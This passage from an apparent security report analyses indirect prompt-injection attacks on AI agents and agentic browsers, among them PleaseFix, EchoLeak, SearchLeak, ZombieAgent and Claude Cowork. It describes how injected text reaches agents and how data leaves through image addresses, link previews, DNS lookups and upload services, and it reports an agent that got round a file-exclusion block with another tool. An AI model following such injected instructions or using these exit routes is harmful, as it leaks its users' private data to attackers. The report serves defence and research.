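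In the ZombieAgent attack, ChatGPT supplied the addresses, but an outside server sent the new emails. Morris II, a self-copying prompt, instead spread through the email assistants themselves. For ZombieAgent to spread further, each new recipient also had to use ChatGPT with a connected mailbox and ask it to do something there. A mail filter might notice the outside server sending the same message to many employees. The researchers demonstrated the technique, but Radware says only that a worm-like campaign inside companies could happen.

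### PleaseFix: from a calendar invitation to local files

An agentic browser is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click buttons and fill in forms for the user. It can use any site where the user is signed in, so it doesn't need a separate connector for each service.

Ordinary browsers enforce a rule called the same-origin policy, which stops a page from one site from reading or interacting with content from another, so a hostile page in one tab can't read the email in the next. But an agent working in both tabs can carry text or instructions between them. *Site Isolation is Dead*, by Lee, Keum and colleagues, explains that these agents often have to work across such boundaries to complete a task. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) examines seven agentic browsers and finds that their agents varied widely in how they could interact with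 web content. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, recommends that developers extend the same-origin policy to the agents.

In March 2026, Zenity (2026) announced PleaseFix, a family of attacks on agentic browsers. The name refers to ClickFix, a scam in which a fake error message persuades people to run a harmful command on their own computer. In a PleaseFix attack, the attacker manipulates the agent instead of the user. One of the attacks used a calendar invitation to steal files from the computer of someone using Comet, Perplexity's agentic browser.

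Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack on Comet that began with a meeting invitation. The invitation contained ordinary job interview details, followed by many blank lines and then the injected text. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, the injected text sent the agent to the attacker's website, supposedly to complete the acceptance. The website directed it through folders on the user's computer to a file containing passwords. Comet read the file, put its contents in a web address and opened that address.

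Any browser can display files on the computer if the user types in the right kind of address. Comet's agent could also open local files, but it decided for itself when a task required doing so. Zenity Labs calls the weakness "intent collision", meaning that the agent merges the user's request and the attacker's instructions into one plan. The user asked only to accept a meeting, but by the time Comet reached the website, it treated opening local files as part of that task.

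The researchers ran the attack on the live product, using two of their own Google accounts and a file of dummy credentials. They report no success rate, but say an attacker can refine an invitation on test accounts until it works reliably, then send it to the real target once. Comet displayed a warning after the data had gone in one run, and no warning in another that ran in the background. The demonstration involved a personal computer, but a company faces the same risk if employees use such a browser on computers that hold work files.

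The second attack announced in March targeted 1Password, a password manager. If its browser extension was unlocked, the hijacked agent could access the stored credentials. According to Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, the researchers used this access to take over the victim's entire 1Password account.

Perplexity classed the file theft as critical and changed Comet's code so that users could still open local files but the agent could not, regardless of the model's output. Four days after the first patch, in January 2026, the researchers found they could get past it by writing the file's address differently. Perplexity issued another patch, and Zenity Labs confirmed on 13 February that it worked. The researchers have since reported a second way around the block. EchoLeak got past Copilot's link filter in much the same way. A block in code is still stronger than relying on the model to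 refuse, but it has to cover every form of address that the browser accepts.

### Five browsers at Black Hat

Zenity's researchers presented a wider set of PleaseFix attacks at Black Hat in August 2026. The attacks targeted Comet, Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Microsoft's Copilot Edge, according to the news site CTech. *Pwning Agentic Browsers with PleaseFix* (Cohen and Bargury, 2026) lists results ranging from stolen source code to unwanted orders on Amazon.

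The attack on Claude in Chrome exposed the most office data. According to Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, a hostile email took effect when the victim asked Claude to summarise recent messages. The researchers copied the contents of a Gmail inbox, gave themselves access to every file in a Google Drive account and took over accounts on Slack, X and Claude itself. Changing the password would not end their access to the Drive files, because the agent had changed the files' sharing settings. An attack can therefore have lasting effects even if the agent stores nothing in memory.

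The attacks did not always work with the "zero human intervention" claimed in Zenity's summary of the research. In the mode where Claude is meant to ask before acting, part of the attack worked without approval, but the Google Drive attack needed the victim to approve a plan that included Google Drive. The victim might well have agreed, since the plan looked reasonable.

Another technique, HistoryFixing, places false entries in the browser's history, which the agent later treats as facts about the user. It takes one click, by either the user or the agent, and the entries stay until someone clears the history. The researchers used it in Edge to extract the victim's browsing history, and in Atlas to add the attacker to a private GitHub repository. Turning off an assistant's memory feature might not stop this, because the browser keeps its own history.

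Some demonstrations caused harm other than data theft. Atlas sent phishing messages to the victim's WhatsApp contacts and arranged an Amazon purchase for the attacker. The agents in Comet and Gemini reached programs running on the victim's computer and gave the researchers control of the machine. These attacks show how much an agentic browser can do with a user's access, but they add little evidence about the theft of company data.

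SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reported in August that the Claude and Atlas flaws remained unpatched. The researchers had told Anthropic about them in December 2025 and January 2026, and OpenAI in January. Anthropic's undated announcement *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes newer protections that scan web content and check each action before Claude takes it. In Anthropic's tests, 17.6% of the attacks that reached Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded without these protections. With them, none succeeded against Claude Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. Anthropic doesn't say whether the tests included Zenity's attack, so the figures don't show whether that attack still works.

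Zenity's descriptions differ on whether these are vulnerabilities. The March announcement calls PleaseFix a family of "critical vulnerabilities", while Bargury (2026), in *PleaseFix*, describes the browsers' underlying behaviour as "design choices, not vulnerabilities". The distinction affects what a vendor can repair. Perplexity could stop Comet's agent from opening local files because the agent can do most of its work without them. A vendor can't as easily stop an agent from reading web pages and acting on sites where the user is signed in, because users want it to do both.

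## Which trust boundary fails in these cases?

The agents in these cases mostly opened only what their permissions allowed. In SearchLeak, a link made Copilot search data that the employee was authorised to access, as ThaiCERT notes. The permission checks passed because they depend on the account behind a request, which belonged to an employee or to an agent the company had set up. But the instruction to make the request came from someone with no permissions, and the products had no reliable check on whose instruction the agent was following.

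### A compiler that overwrote the bills

Programmers have known about this kind of fault since the 1970s. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) dates it to 1977. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file for its debugging notes. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to a protected directory because it recorded statistics there, but the directory also held the company's billing records. When a customer named the billing file as the file for the notes, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

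The compiler had authority from both the customer and Tymshare, but no way to specify which authority to use for a particular file. Hardy calls a program in this position a confused deputy.

The obvious fixes didn't work. The compiler could have refused the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files. It could have refused the whole directory, but some users had good reason to write there. Each new rule broke something or created another vulnerability, and the rule for opening a file eventually needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s. The filters and allow lists in the agent cases have needed similar patching. Hardy's solution was a capability, a token that identifies a file and gives permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for their own file and would have none for the billing file.

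Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy problem in which untrusted content exploits the user's authority. They point out that an agent needs permission to read an inbox, which is also a source of hostile instructions. They want each tool call checked for both who granted the authority and where the content behind the call came from. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines a confused deputy equally broadly: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

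*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines a confused deputy more narrowly, as an agent that uses its own higher permissions to fetch something the signed-in user isn't allowed to see, such as a list of everyone's salaries. EchoLeak doesn't meet that definition, because the employee could have opened everything Copilot read. Limiting an agent to its user's permissions addresses the narrower problem, but Copilot already had that limit when EchoLeak worked. The unattended Copilot Studio agent that gave customer records to an outsider comes closer to the narrow definition, although the outsider wasn't a signed-in user.

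### What "LLM scope violation" adds

Aim Labs calls the fault in EchoLeak an "LLM scope violation". By Ravia's definition, this occurs when an attacker's instructions in untrusted input make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In his view, this breaks the principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system gets only the access it needs. An email from outside the company should have no access to the company's internal data.

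Ravia compares the model to a Unix program that runs with its owner's permissions, whoever starts it. A less privileged program can use such a program to reach files it couldn't open itself. In EchoLeak, the email had no permissions, and Copilot read the data for it. This is the confused deputy problem again, but Ravia's term also places the fault inside the context, after retrieval has finished and every permission check has passed.

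The definition fits less well when the agent goes looking for more data. In the GitHub attack, the private code entered the context only after the agent read the hostile bug report and followed its instructions to fetch the code. The older term covers both data already in the context and data the agent fetches later.

Reddy and Gujral describe a scope violation as the AI being tricked into violating its trust boundary, which suggests that the model had such a boundary. Products label the parts of a context, but a label protects the data only if the model acts on it.

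### How a model judges who is speaking

The labels mark each part of the context with a role, such as the user's message, the model's own reasoning or the output of a tool. Developers train models to follow the user and to treat tool output as information. The model should therefore treat an email or web page that an agent fetches only as information.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, find that models identify who is speaking mainly by how the text sounds. They built probes, small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity which role the model assigns to text. They trained the probes on ordinary web text, putting the same passages inside each of five role tags. Because only the tags differed, the probes could learn only how a tag affects the model's internal activity.

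The researchers then took messages that real users had written to chatbots and tagged them as tool output. Across four models, the probes still gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from the user, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool. Text that sounds like a user's request can therefore gain the same authority as a real request, even when the product has correctly labelled it as tool output.

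The researchers tested whether this matters for theft by giving an agent access to a computer with a file of secrets and asking it to summarise a web page. Text injected into the page told the agent to upload the file. They ran 100 attacks. Ordinary injected text succeeded in 0% to 2% of attempts on every model but one, where it succeeded in 26%. An attack designed to exploit role confusion succeeded in 56% to 70% of attempts.

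In a further 1,000 attempts, the upload command stayed the same while the text around it varied. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probes scored the command as least like a user's request, and 70% of the time when they scored it as most like one. The relationship also held among wordings of the same kind, so one especially persuasive phrase is less likely to explain the result.

Ordinary attacks may have had a low success rate because the models identified the text as coming from a web page, or because they recognised a familiar attack. Ye and colleagues favour the second explanation, because a model that had identified the source should have ignored the command however the attacker worded it. They add that training a model to treat every upload request as suspicious would also make it treat its user's own requests that way.

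The probes covered only four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and larger models may represent roles differently. Tests of the designed attack covered six OpenAI models, up to the full GPT-5, and companies now use newer ones.

Identifying the source of every instruction would not settle every case, because users often want an agent to follow outside instructions. Siu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website. The agent should use the oven temperature in the recipe, even though a stranger wrote it. They therefore define indirect prompt injection as an instruction that comes from an unauthorised source and results in an action that doesn't serve the user's task. Whether an action serves the task can be hard to judge at work, where an employee may ask an agent to deal with a support ticket or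 bug report that the employee hasn't read.

Some agent features, such as skills, mix instructions and outside content by design. A skill is a package of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) explains that an attack on conventional software exploits a program's failure to separate code from data, while for skills "no such separation is defined". It cites a survey in which 17,822 of 142,836 published skills referred to untrusted outside sources for instructions.

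### Is it like SQL injection?

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, and in 2025 he still wrote that the two have "the same underlying problem". The fix for SQL injection is a parameterised query, a command with a blank in it. The database treats whatever fills the blank as a value, never as a command, however it is worded.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection because the comparison suggests that a similar cure exists. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the NCSC in December 2025, technical director David C argues that a language model has no counterpart to the blank in a parameterised SQL query, which keeps data separate from instructions. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, and makes no inherent distinction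 between instructions and data. Developers can train a model to prioritise some text, or they can mark other text as data, but neither method makes that distinction inherent to the model.

David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, he argues, but with a language model they can only make attacks less likely and limit the damage. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model. SQL injection peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases that few of them had protected, and he fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add AI to most of their applications.

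Brodt and colleagues also reject the comparison, but they list the same root cause for both attacks, a lack of separation between instructions and input. They stress that SQL injection mostly affects the database and gives the same result each time, whereas prompt injection can exploit any permission the application has and may work on one attempt and fail on the next. Willison doesn't claim that the fix for SQL injection would work for prompt injection either, so he and the NCSC disagree less about the technology than about what developers will conclude from the name.

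Semgrep, which sells software security tools, partly answers the NCSC by arguing that Hardy's capabilities can manage confusable deputies too. *DelegateGuard* (2026) also places the root cause outside the model, in "delegation without attenuation", which means that an agent handing part of a job to another agent passes on more authority than that part needs, and for longer. Developers can limit that authority without teaching the model to recognise an attack. However, the paper does not claim to solve prompt injection, and tighter limits help less when the task itself needs sensitive data, as when an agent has to read an employee's mail to summarise it.

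The NCSC's view that there may never be a complete fix is a forecast, and David C himself says only that there is "a good chance" of this. Ye and colleagues show that the separation failed in the models they examined, but they leave open how to train or design a model with firm role boundaries.

### Three conditions together

If the model can't reliably tell whose instructions it is reading, the risk depends on what an attacker could achieve by instructing it. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three conditions for data theft: the agent has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate outward in a way that could carry the data. All three must hold at once, because the attacker needs data worth stealing, a way to instruct the agent, and a way to get the data out.

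The three conditions may come from different tools, each harmless alone. Willison is especially concerned about users who combine tools from several suppliers, because no single supplier controls the result. The GitHub connector, however, met all three by itself.

| Case | Entry point | Data within reach | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI | A message in a public channel | A key in a private channel | A link the user clicked |
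| EchoLeak | An email | Whatever was in Copilot's context | An image request passed on by a Teams server |
| GitHub connector | A bug report on a public repository | Private repositories | A proposed change on the public repository |
| AgentFlayer (ChatGPT) | An uploaded document | Files in Google Drive | An image request to Azure storage |
| ShadowLeak | An email | The user's Gmail | A page request from OpenAI's servers |
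| ForcedLeak | A web enquiry form | Sales leads | An image request to a lapsed domain |
| Notion AI | A job applicant's CV | The hiring tracker | An image request |
| ZombieAgent | An email | The user's Gmail | A series of ready-made addresses |
| PleaseFix (Comet) | A calendar invitation | Files on the user's computer | A page the agent opened |
| SearchLeak | A link to Copilot's search page | Email, calendar and files | An image request passed on by Bing |
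| AgentForger | A link to ChatGPT's agent builder | Connected mail, chats and files | Email sent by the new agent |
| RovoBlast | A link to Rovo's chat | Company records and connected services | Rovo's research tool |
| SalesBleed | A web enquiry form | Customer accounts and deal sizes | A site-name lookup or a Slack link preview |
| ReLeak | An email | Confidential data available to Copilot | An image, a saved file or the code sandbox |

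Every row has all three parts, but that is weak support for Willison's test. This report only includes attacks that give an outsider a route to internal data, so each row was bound to have an entry point, some data and an exit. The fixes are better evidence. Willison writes that vendors usually fixed such flaws by closing the exit, and the attacks then stopped working even though the model could still follow injected text. For example, after OpenAI closed ShadowLeak's exit, Radware had to find another one for ZombieAgent.

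The cases don't all support Willison's claim that an attacker can "easily" trick an agent that meets the three conditions. Radware needed several attempts to make ShadowLeak work, so the conditions make theft possible but don't guarantee it. Removing one of them also doesn't protect an agent from other kinds of harm. Prompt Mines, for example, corrupted Salesforce records without sending any data out.

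### When the instruction arrives as the user's own

One-click attacks fit the test less obviously. Willison counts any mechanism that lets an attacker's text reach the model as exposure to untrusted content, which includes a link with a question in its address. But a company applying the test would probably list the emails, documents and web pages that its agent reads, and could easily overlook the box where its own employees type their prompts.

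The framework from Siu and colleagues has four requirements: the agent pursues a permitted task, each action serves that task, instructions come from authorised sources, and data goes only where it is allowed to go. In SearchLeak, the attacker's text arrived through such a link as the request of a signed-in employee, so the source looked authorised to Copilot, and searching the mailbox was the task. Only the fourth requirement would clearly have exposed the theft. A perfect record of the text's origin would also have shown that it came from the attacker, but Copilot had only the employee's session as evidence of the source.

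The trust boundary therefore failed here in the web page, which treated a link's text as the user's request, so even a model without role confusion would have followed it.

### Nine properties that the three conditions leave out

Two attacks can meet Willison's conditions and still need different defences. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026), written partly by staff of Microsoft's Security Response Center, classifies indirect prompt injection by nine properties. Each property has two possible values and affects what a defence has to observe or control. The paper applies them to six real attacks, including the one on GitHub. Most of the examples below apply them to other cases in this account.

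| Property | The two possibilities | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Trusted or untrusted under the system's policy | A colleague's Slack message may count as trusted |
| Fragmentation | One piece of injected text or several | Comet got its instructions from an invitation and then a website |
| Visibility | Visible to the user or hidden | The CV given to Notion AI had hidden text |
| Readability | Plain to a human reader or in need of decoding | A PDF gave a Claude agent an encoded command |
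| Condition | Always active or only in some circumstances | Rehberger's text could act only for a chief executive |
| Lasting change | One session or a change to what the agent retains | ZombieAgent stored rules in ChatGPT's memory |
| Topic | Related to the user's task or not | The GitHub attack came in a bug report the user wanted handled |
| Effect | A change in the agent's actions or only in their content | EchoLeak added an image address to an answer |
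| User's task | Completed or disrupted | Rovo still gave sensible advice about tickets |

EchoLeak and the GitHub attack both meet the three conditions, but they differ in the row on effect. The GitHub agent took extra actions, which a check on its tool calls could detect. In the EchoLeak attack that Ravia describes, Copilot only had to answer the employee's question, and the content of its answer leaked the data.

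A defence may restrict what untrusted documents can make an agent do, but if the agent saves an instruction from one of them, it may later retrieve that instruction as part of its own trusted memory. Chang and colleagues say the defence needs separate controls on what the agent stores and reuses.

The taxonomy doesn't help with the one-click attacks, because it treats a user's direct instructions as the task that everything else is judged against. It does show how narrow existing tests are. Chang and colleagues examined nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of attacks for measuring defences. The taxonomy's properties, taken two at a time, give 144 combinations of values, and 19 of them (13%) appear in none of the benchmarks. Of the 36 combinations that pair two less common values, such as hidden text that also changes the agent's memory, 15 are missing.

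To test whether such gaps matter, the researchers ran 40 office tasks with injected text from the AgentDojo benchmark on GPT-5.6-Luna, a recent OpenAI model, with no added defence. None of the attacks succeeded. The researchers then generated a variant of each, with injected text that acted only under a stated condition, stayed on the user's topic and changed only content. Seven of the 40 variants succeeded. This fits Ye and colleagues' view that models resist attacks they recognise, but the variants may also have been harder to tell from legitimate text, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

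## Which tools and features carry the data out?

To steal data for an attacker, an agent has to gather it and then send it out. Companies usually know what data their agents can gather, since they bought them for that purpose, but it is harder to foresee how the data could leave. Of the fourteen attacks in the table of entry points and exits above, only AgentForger used a tool made for sending messages, and only the GitHub attack used one made for publishing. In the other twelve, the data left through a feature meant for showing, reading or calculating something.

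That count partly reflects where researchers look. Email tools are an obvious danger, and an unexpected route is more worth reporting. Even so, a company that listed only the tools its agent uses to send information would have missed most of these routes.

### The gathering tools mostly did their job

The agents searched mail, queried customer records and read files much as their makers intended. In SalesBleed, for example, the agent ran the same kind of record query that a salesperson's question would have triggered.

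Antigravity, Google's AI tool for programmers, refuses by default to open files that a project marks as excluded, which often contain passwords. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* describes a PromptArmor test in which the model met this refusal and then read the file with another tool that the rule didn't cover. The injected text included a request for the passwords but no instructions for getting around the block, so the model worked out how to do that itself.

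### Six characters in an address

An address needs very little extra text to carry a secret. Take this invented one:

`pictures.example/logo.png?v=482915`

Suppose a picture's address ends in 482915, a login code the agent found in an email. The attacker wrote the rest of the address, and the agent added only those six digits. When a browser requests the picture, the code appears in the server's log. The server can even return a real logo. Many websites end picture addresses with a version number, so little about this one would alert a person or trigger a filter.

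A short web address can also leak a whole file if it contains a download link. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft Copilot Cowork, an agent that could email its own user without approval. These emails could contain external images, which loaded when the user opened the message. OneDrive can create download links that work without a further login. Injected text could make the agent put such a link into an image's address, and the attacker could then download the file.

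The exits differ in which machine makes the request, which determines what a company can see and which block works.

| Exit channel | Who makes the request | What the company could log | Which block applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image in an answer | The employee's browser | The request, which may name only a permitted site | A content security policy, or no outside images |
| Clickable link | The employee's browser, after a click | The click and the address | A web filter, or no links in answers |
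| Link preview | The chat service's server | The chat message containing the link | A setting that turns off previews |
| Domain-name lookup | The employee's computer or the vendor's server | Lookups from its own computers | A directory server that refuses unapproved names |
| The agent's own web request | Usually the vendor's server | Whatever activity records the vendor provides | A vendor rule on which addresses the agent may open |
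| Code in a sandbox | The machine that runs the sandbox, often the vendor's | Often only the vendor's activity records | Network limits on the sandbox |

The table leaves out thefts in which the agent makes private material public, as in the GitHub attack. Rehberger reports an early example in which injected text could make ChatGPT switch a user's private GitHub repositories to public through a plugin called Chat with Code. None of the blocks in the table is designed to stop that.

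### Images and links in the browser

Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* notes that other vendors soon followed Microsoft's 2023 fix for data leaks through images in Bing Chat. But each vendor had to block these leaks in every program that displays answers. According to Rehberger, OpenAI's check on image URLs didn't cover ChatGPT's phone apps at first, and the macOS app launched in 2024 without it.

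A company can log an image request because it starts on an employee's computer. The log is most useful when the request goes to an unfamiliar server. In SearchLeak the request went to Bing, and ThaiCERT advises administrators to look for abnormal connections to Bing's image service. Administrators would first have to establish what traffic to that service is normal, since employees may also use it to search for pictures.

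Amazon removed the clickable-link exit from Amazon Q for Business, its workplace assistant, by no longer displaying links, as Rehberger notes.

### Link previews: the chat program clicks first

Chat programs such as Slack and Telegram automatically preview links, a feature that dates from when people posted them. In February 2026, PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* examined what happens when these programs preview links posted by AI agents.

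Injected text makes the agent reply with a link that has private data in its address. If the chat program shows link previews, it requests that address as soon as the reply arrives, which sends the data out even if the user never clicks the link.

PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, a popular agent at the time, was exposed in its default setup on Telegram. PromptArmor also opened a site where people could test combinations of agent and chat program. The site recorded each preview request and any data sent with it, and people could report which agent had caused the request or that no preview had appeared. Apostol's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* lists Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio, and Slack with certain bots, among the risky combinations.

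Participants chose what to test, so the results don't show what share of agents has the problem. The results also cover only the step where data leaves the agent, and an attacker would still have to get the model to follow the injected text.

Willison (2024) had explained this risk eighteen months earlier and passed on Rehberger's advice that software posting to Slack can turn off previews of its links. OpenClaw has a similar setting for Telegram, and PromptArmor says that data stopped leaving once it was changed. The block is therefore easy to apply, but developers have to know they need it. Later in 2026, Zenity found that Agentforce's Slack messages could also leak data through link previews, and ReLeak's saved-file route worked in much the same way.

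PromptArmor wants chat platforms to offer preview settings, ideally for individual chats and channels, and agent developers to use them. Apostol writes that PromptArmor puts most of the responsibility on the platforms, but PromptArmor's post divides it more evenly.

### Lookups from code that was supposed to be isolated

The attacker could send the login code out through a domain-name lookup, as in Poireault's account of SalesBleed, by moving it to the front of the site's name in the invented address. A name holds only about 250 characters, but a program can make many lookups.

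*Cracks in the Bedrock* (Hadad, 2026) reports the same way out of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform on which companies build and run agents. AgentCore's code interpreter has a sandbox mode meant to cut programs off from outside networks, but researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that programs in the sandbox could still send and receive data through lookups. They examined the platform itself and didn't show an outsider stealing a particular company's data.

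DNS lookups are easy to overlook because they seem like preparation for a connection. A company can record the lookups its own computers make and refuse unfamiliar names, but it can't do either for code that runs on a vendor's servers, so it has to rely on the vendor's description of the sandbox. ReLeak showed that Microsoft's description was wrong.

### When the agent opens the page itself

When the request comes from the vendor's servers, as in ShadowLeak, the vendor has to decide which URLs an agent may open. Rules based on who wrote the URL have worked better than instructing the model to be careful.

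Anthropic's tool for fetching web pages follows a rule of this kind. In the ordinary Claude chat, it opens only addresses that the user typed or that a web search returned, exactly as written, so Claude can't add a secret to an address and open the result. Willison reported in July 2026 that Ayush Paul had found a way around the rule, because the tool could also open links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site with a link for each letter, much like ZombieAgent's set of addresses, and used it to extract the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed the flaw by stopping the tool from following links in fetched pages.

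According to Willison, Anthropic's rules for developers who build their own products with this tool also allow any address in the user's message. Many applications paste outside text, such as an email, into that message, so an attacker's address can pass as one the user supplied.

### Claude Cowork: files sent to another customer's account

In January 2026, Anthropic released Cowork, an agent for everyday office work, as a research preview. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how Cowork could send a user's files to an attacker.

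The user in the demonstration connected Cowork to a folder of confidential property appraisals and loan estimates, and uploaded a Word document of the sort people share online. The document appeared to be a skill for analysing property, but it contained instructions, hidden in tiny white text, to upload the largest file Cowork could find. When the user asked Cowork to analyse the folder with the skill, Cowork uploaded the file without asking for approval.

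Cowork runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that can contact very few outside sites. One is Anthropic's service for developers, which accepts file uploads. The hidden text included a key to the attacker's Anthropic account, so the file went there. The attacker could then ask Claude questions about it. The file, a loan estimate, contained financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers.

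PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, a smaller model. In a separate test, a user developing an AI tool uploaded a malicious technical guide, and the more resistant Opus 4.5 also leaked customer records through the same channel. PromptArmor did not report a success rate for either model.

Rehberger had found this route three months earlier in Claude's ordinary chat, as Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes. Under a setting called "Package managers only", Claude's code could contact a short list of sites. The first was Anthropic's own service, which accepted file uploads of up to 30 megabytes each. Customers would hardly expect this from the setting's name, since package managers are services that supply ready-made software components. The attack needed network access, which was on by default in certain plans, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for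 Data Exfiltration*.

The attack worked on Rehberger's first attempt, but Claude then repeatedly refused the injected text, partly because the text contained an account key. He eventually found a version that worked reliably.

A company watching its network would at most have seen a connection to Anthropic, which any use of Claude produces. Blocking that connection would have blocked Claude too. Rehberger suggested that the sandbox let Claude contact only the signed-in user's account, which would stop data from leaving this way while keeping Claude available.

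Anthropic said it planned to update Cowork's virtual machine, including how it interacts with the upload service (Apostol, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*). *Claude Cowork Steals Your Files*, a blog post by Rentier Digital, says a partial fix followed in mid-February. These reports are weak evidence that Anthropic has closed this exfiltration route.

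### Why allow lists keep failing

An allow list approves a destination by name without checking what the site will do with a request or who will receive the data.

Some permitted sites forward requests to other sites, as a Teams server did in EchoLeak and Bing did in SearchLeak and ReLeak. Large web companies run many services that fetch outside pages for previews, translation or search, and the person who approves a domain may not know about all of them.

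Others accept data and store it for one of their customers, as Anthropic's upload service did. In January 2026, Willison described a similar attack on the email program Superhuman. When a user asked its assistant to summarise recent mail, a hostile message made the assistant send the contents of dozens of other emails to the attacker's Google Form. Superhuman allowed images from Google's document site, which also hosts Google Forms, and a form can save data included in a web address. Loading an "image" from the form's address therefore submitted the data to the attacker. Superhuman has since fixed the flaw.

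Antigravity's default list was harder to justify because it included a public service for recording incoming web requests, which programmers use for testing. An attacker could set up a page there and wait for the data.

A permitted domain can also change hands without any change to the list, as ForcedLeak's could once its registration lapsed.

Large shared services such as Google and Microsoft are the hardest destinations to approve safely, because approving one in effect approves everyone who can open an account there, including attackers. A narrower rule can name the account as well as the site, as Rehberger proposed, or permit one function instead of a whole domain. These rules take more work to write and maintain, and some services may not offer a way to enforce them.

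Allow lists still help, because they stop an attacker who knows only how to send data to an ordinary server. Willison thinks developers could safely build on Claude's fetching tool if they restricted it to domains that "absolutely cannot be used for exfiltrating data", though he adds that finding such domains is tricky.

### What it would cost to close every exit

Willison considers the exit for data generally the easiest of his three conditions to remove. This is plainly true of some exits. If a product blocks outside images, an answer may lose a logo or a chart, but the product can still display pictures it makes itself. Turning off link previews for an agent's messages removes only a title and a thumbnail.

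Removing links inconveniences employees more, because they use links to check an answer against its sources. A product could keep links to internal documents and remove the rest, as Copilot tried to do before EchoLeak. An employee who asked about a new regulation would then have to search for the official text.

Without web access, an agent can't compare suppliers, read a technical manual or check today's news, and an agentic browser would have no purpose. Anthropic's fix for Paul's attack removed only the ability to follow links from one fetched page to the next. Code in a fully isolated sandbox can analyse a spreadsheet but can't download a missing software component, which is why Anthropic gave Claude's sandbox network access. Blocking DNS lookups as well would stop the code from finding even approved sites by name.

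The agent would also have to stop writing anywhere outsiders can read, so it could no longer reply to a customer, propose a change to a public repository or share a file with a supplier. It could only read internal material and answer the employee in plain text. For example, it could still summarise the week's email about project X, but someone else would have to send the summary to the client.

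## Where was a confirmation step missing, and would one have helped?

Blocking an exfiltration route takes a feature away from everyone. A product can instead keep the feature and require a person to approve a particular use of it. Many agents already ask for confirmation, but mostly before visible actions such as sending an email or deleting a file. They usually don't need approval to search a mailbox or display an image, and EchoLeak needed only an answer containing an image.

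### Four chances to ask

A product could ask someone to confirm before outside text enters the context, before the agent reads private data, before anything contacts an outside address, and before the agent makes a lasting change, such as storing a memory or creating another agent.

| Point | Cases with no question | Cases where a question failed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside text enters the context | Copilot retrieved a stranger's email (EchoLeak, ReLeak); a link's text ran when the page opened (SearchLeak, RovoBlast) | None |
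| The agent reads private data | Copilot searched the user's mail (SearchLeak); Comet opened local files (PleaseFix) | The GitHub connector asked only users who had not chosen "Always Allow" |
| Something contacts an outside address | The browser loaded an image (EchoLeak, ForcedLeak); Deep Research opened a page (ShadowLeak) | Notion AI asked after the request had gone out |
| The agent makes a lasting change | ChatGPT stored the attacker's rules (ZombieAgent) and published a new agent (AgentForger) | A Claude in Chrome user approved a plan that included Google Drive |

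Asking at the first point would often be impractical. An employee who wants a summary of the week's email would have to read a dozen messages to decide whether to approve each one. According to Google, when Gemini finds malicious instructions in a message, it leaves the message out without asking and tells the user that it has excluded some content. Asking is more practical for links that carry a question, because the product can leave the question in the text box until the user presses Enter. CoSnitch worked only because an extra parameter skipped that step.

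Asking the user to confirm before the agent reads data helps if the data is unrelated to the task. In the GitHub attack, the user had asked about a public repository, so a request to open a private one might have looked odd. But the ShadowLeak user had asked Deep Research to go through the day's email, and would have agreed to let it read the mailbox.

Most of the thefts took place at the third point, where products had the fewest confirmation steps. But a useful confirmation prompt isn't easy to write there. In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the browser contacted a Microsoft server, so a notice naming the destination would have reassured the employee. ZombieAgent sent one character per request, so a person would have had to approve a long series of addresses that contained no stolen text.

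Lasting changes are the easiest to cover with a confirmation step. People rarely create an agent or change who can open a folder, so confirming these actions takes them little time. The user can also read a new memory before the agent saves it.

### Questions that came too late or that someone had switched off

Notion AI's confirmation prompt failed because of a programming error, which Notion could fix by asking the user before the agent acts. In the GitHub and Cursor attacks, the users had turned approvals off themselves to save time. In AgentForger, the attacker's text turned them off. The Claude in Chrome user was asked in time, but the request was to approve a plan involving Google Drive, which is much vaguer than a request to give a stranger access to every file in it.

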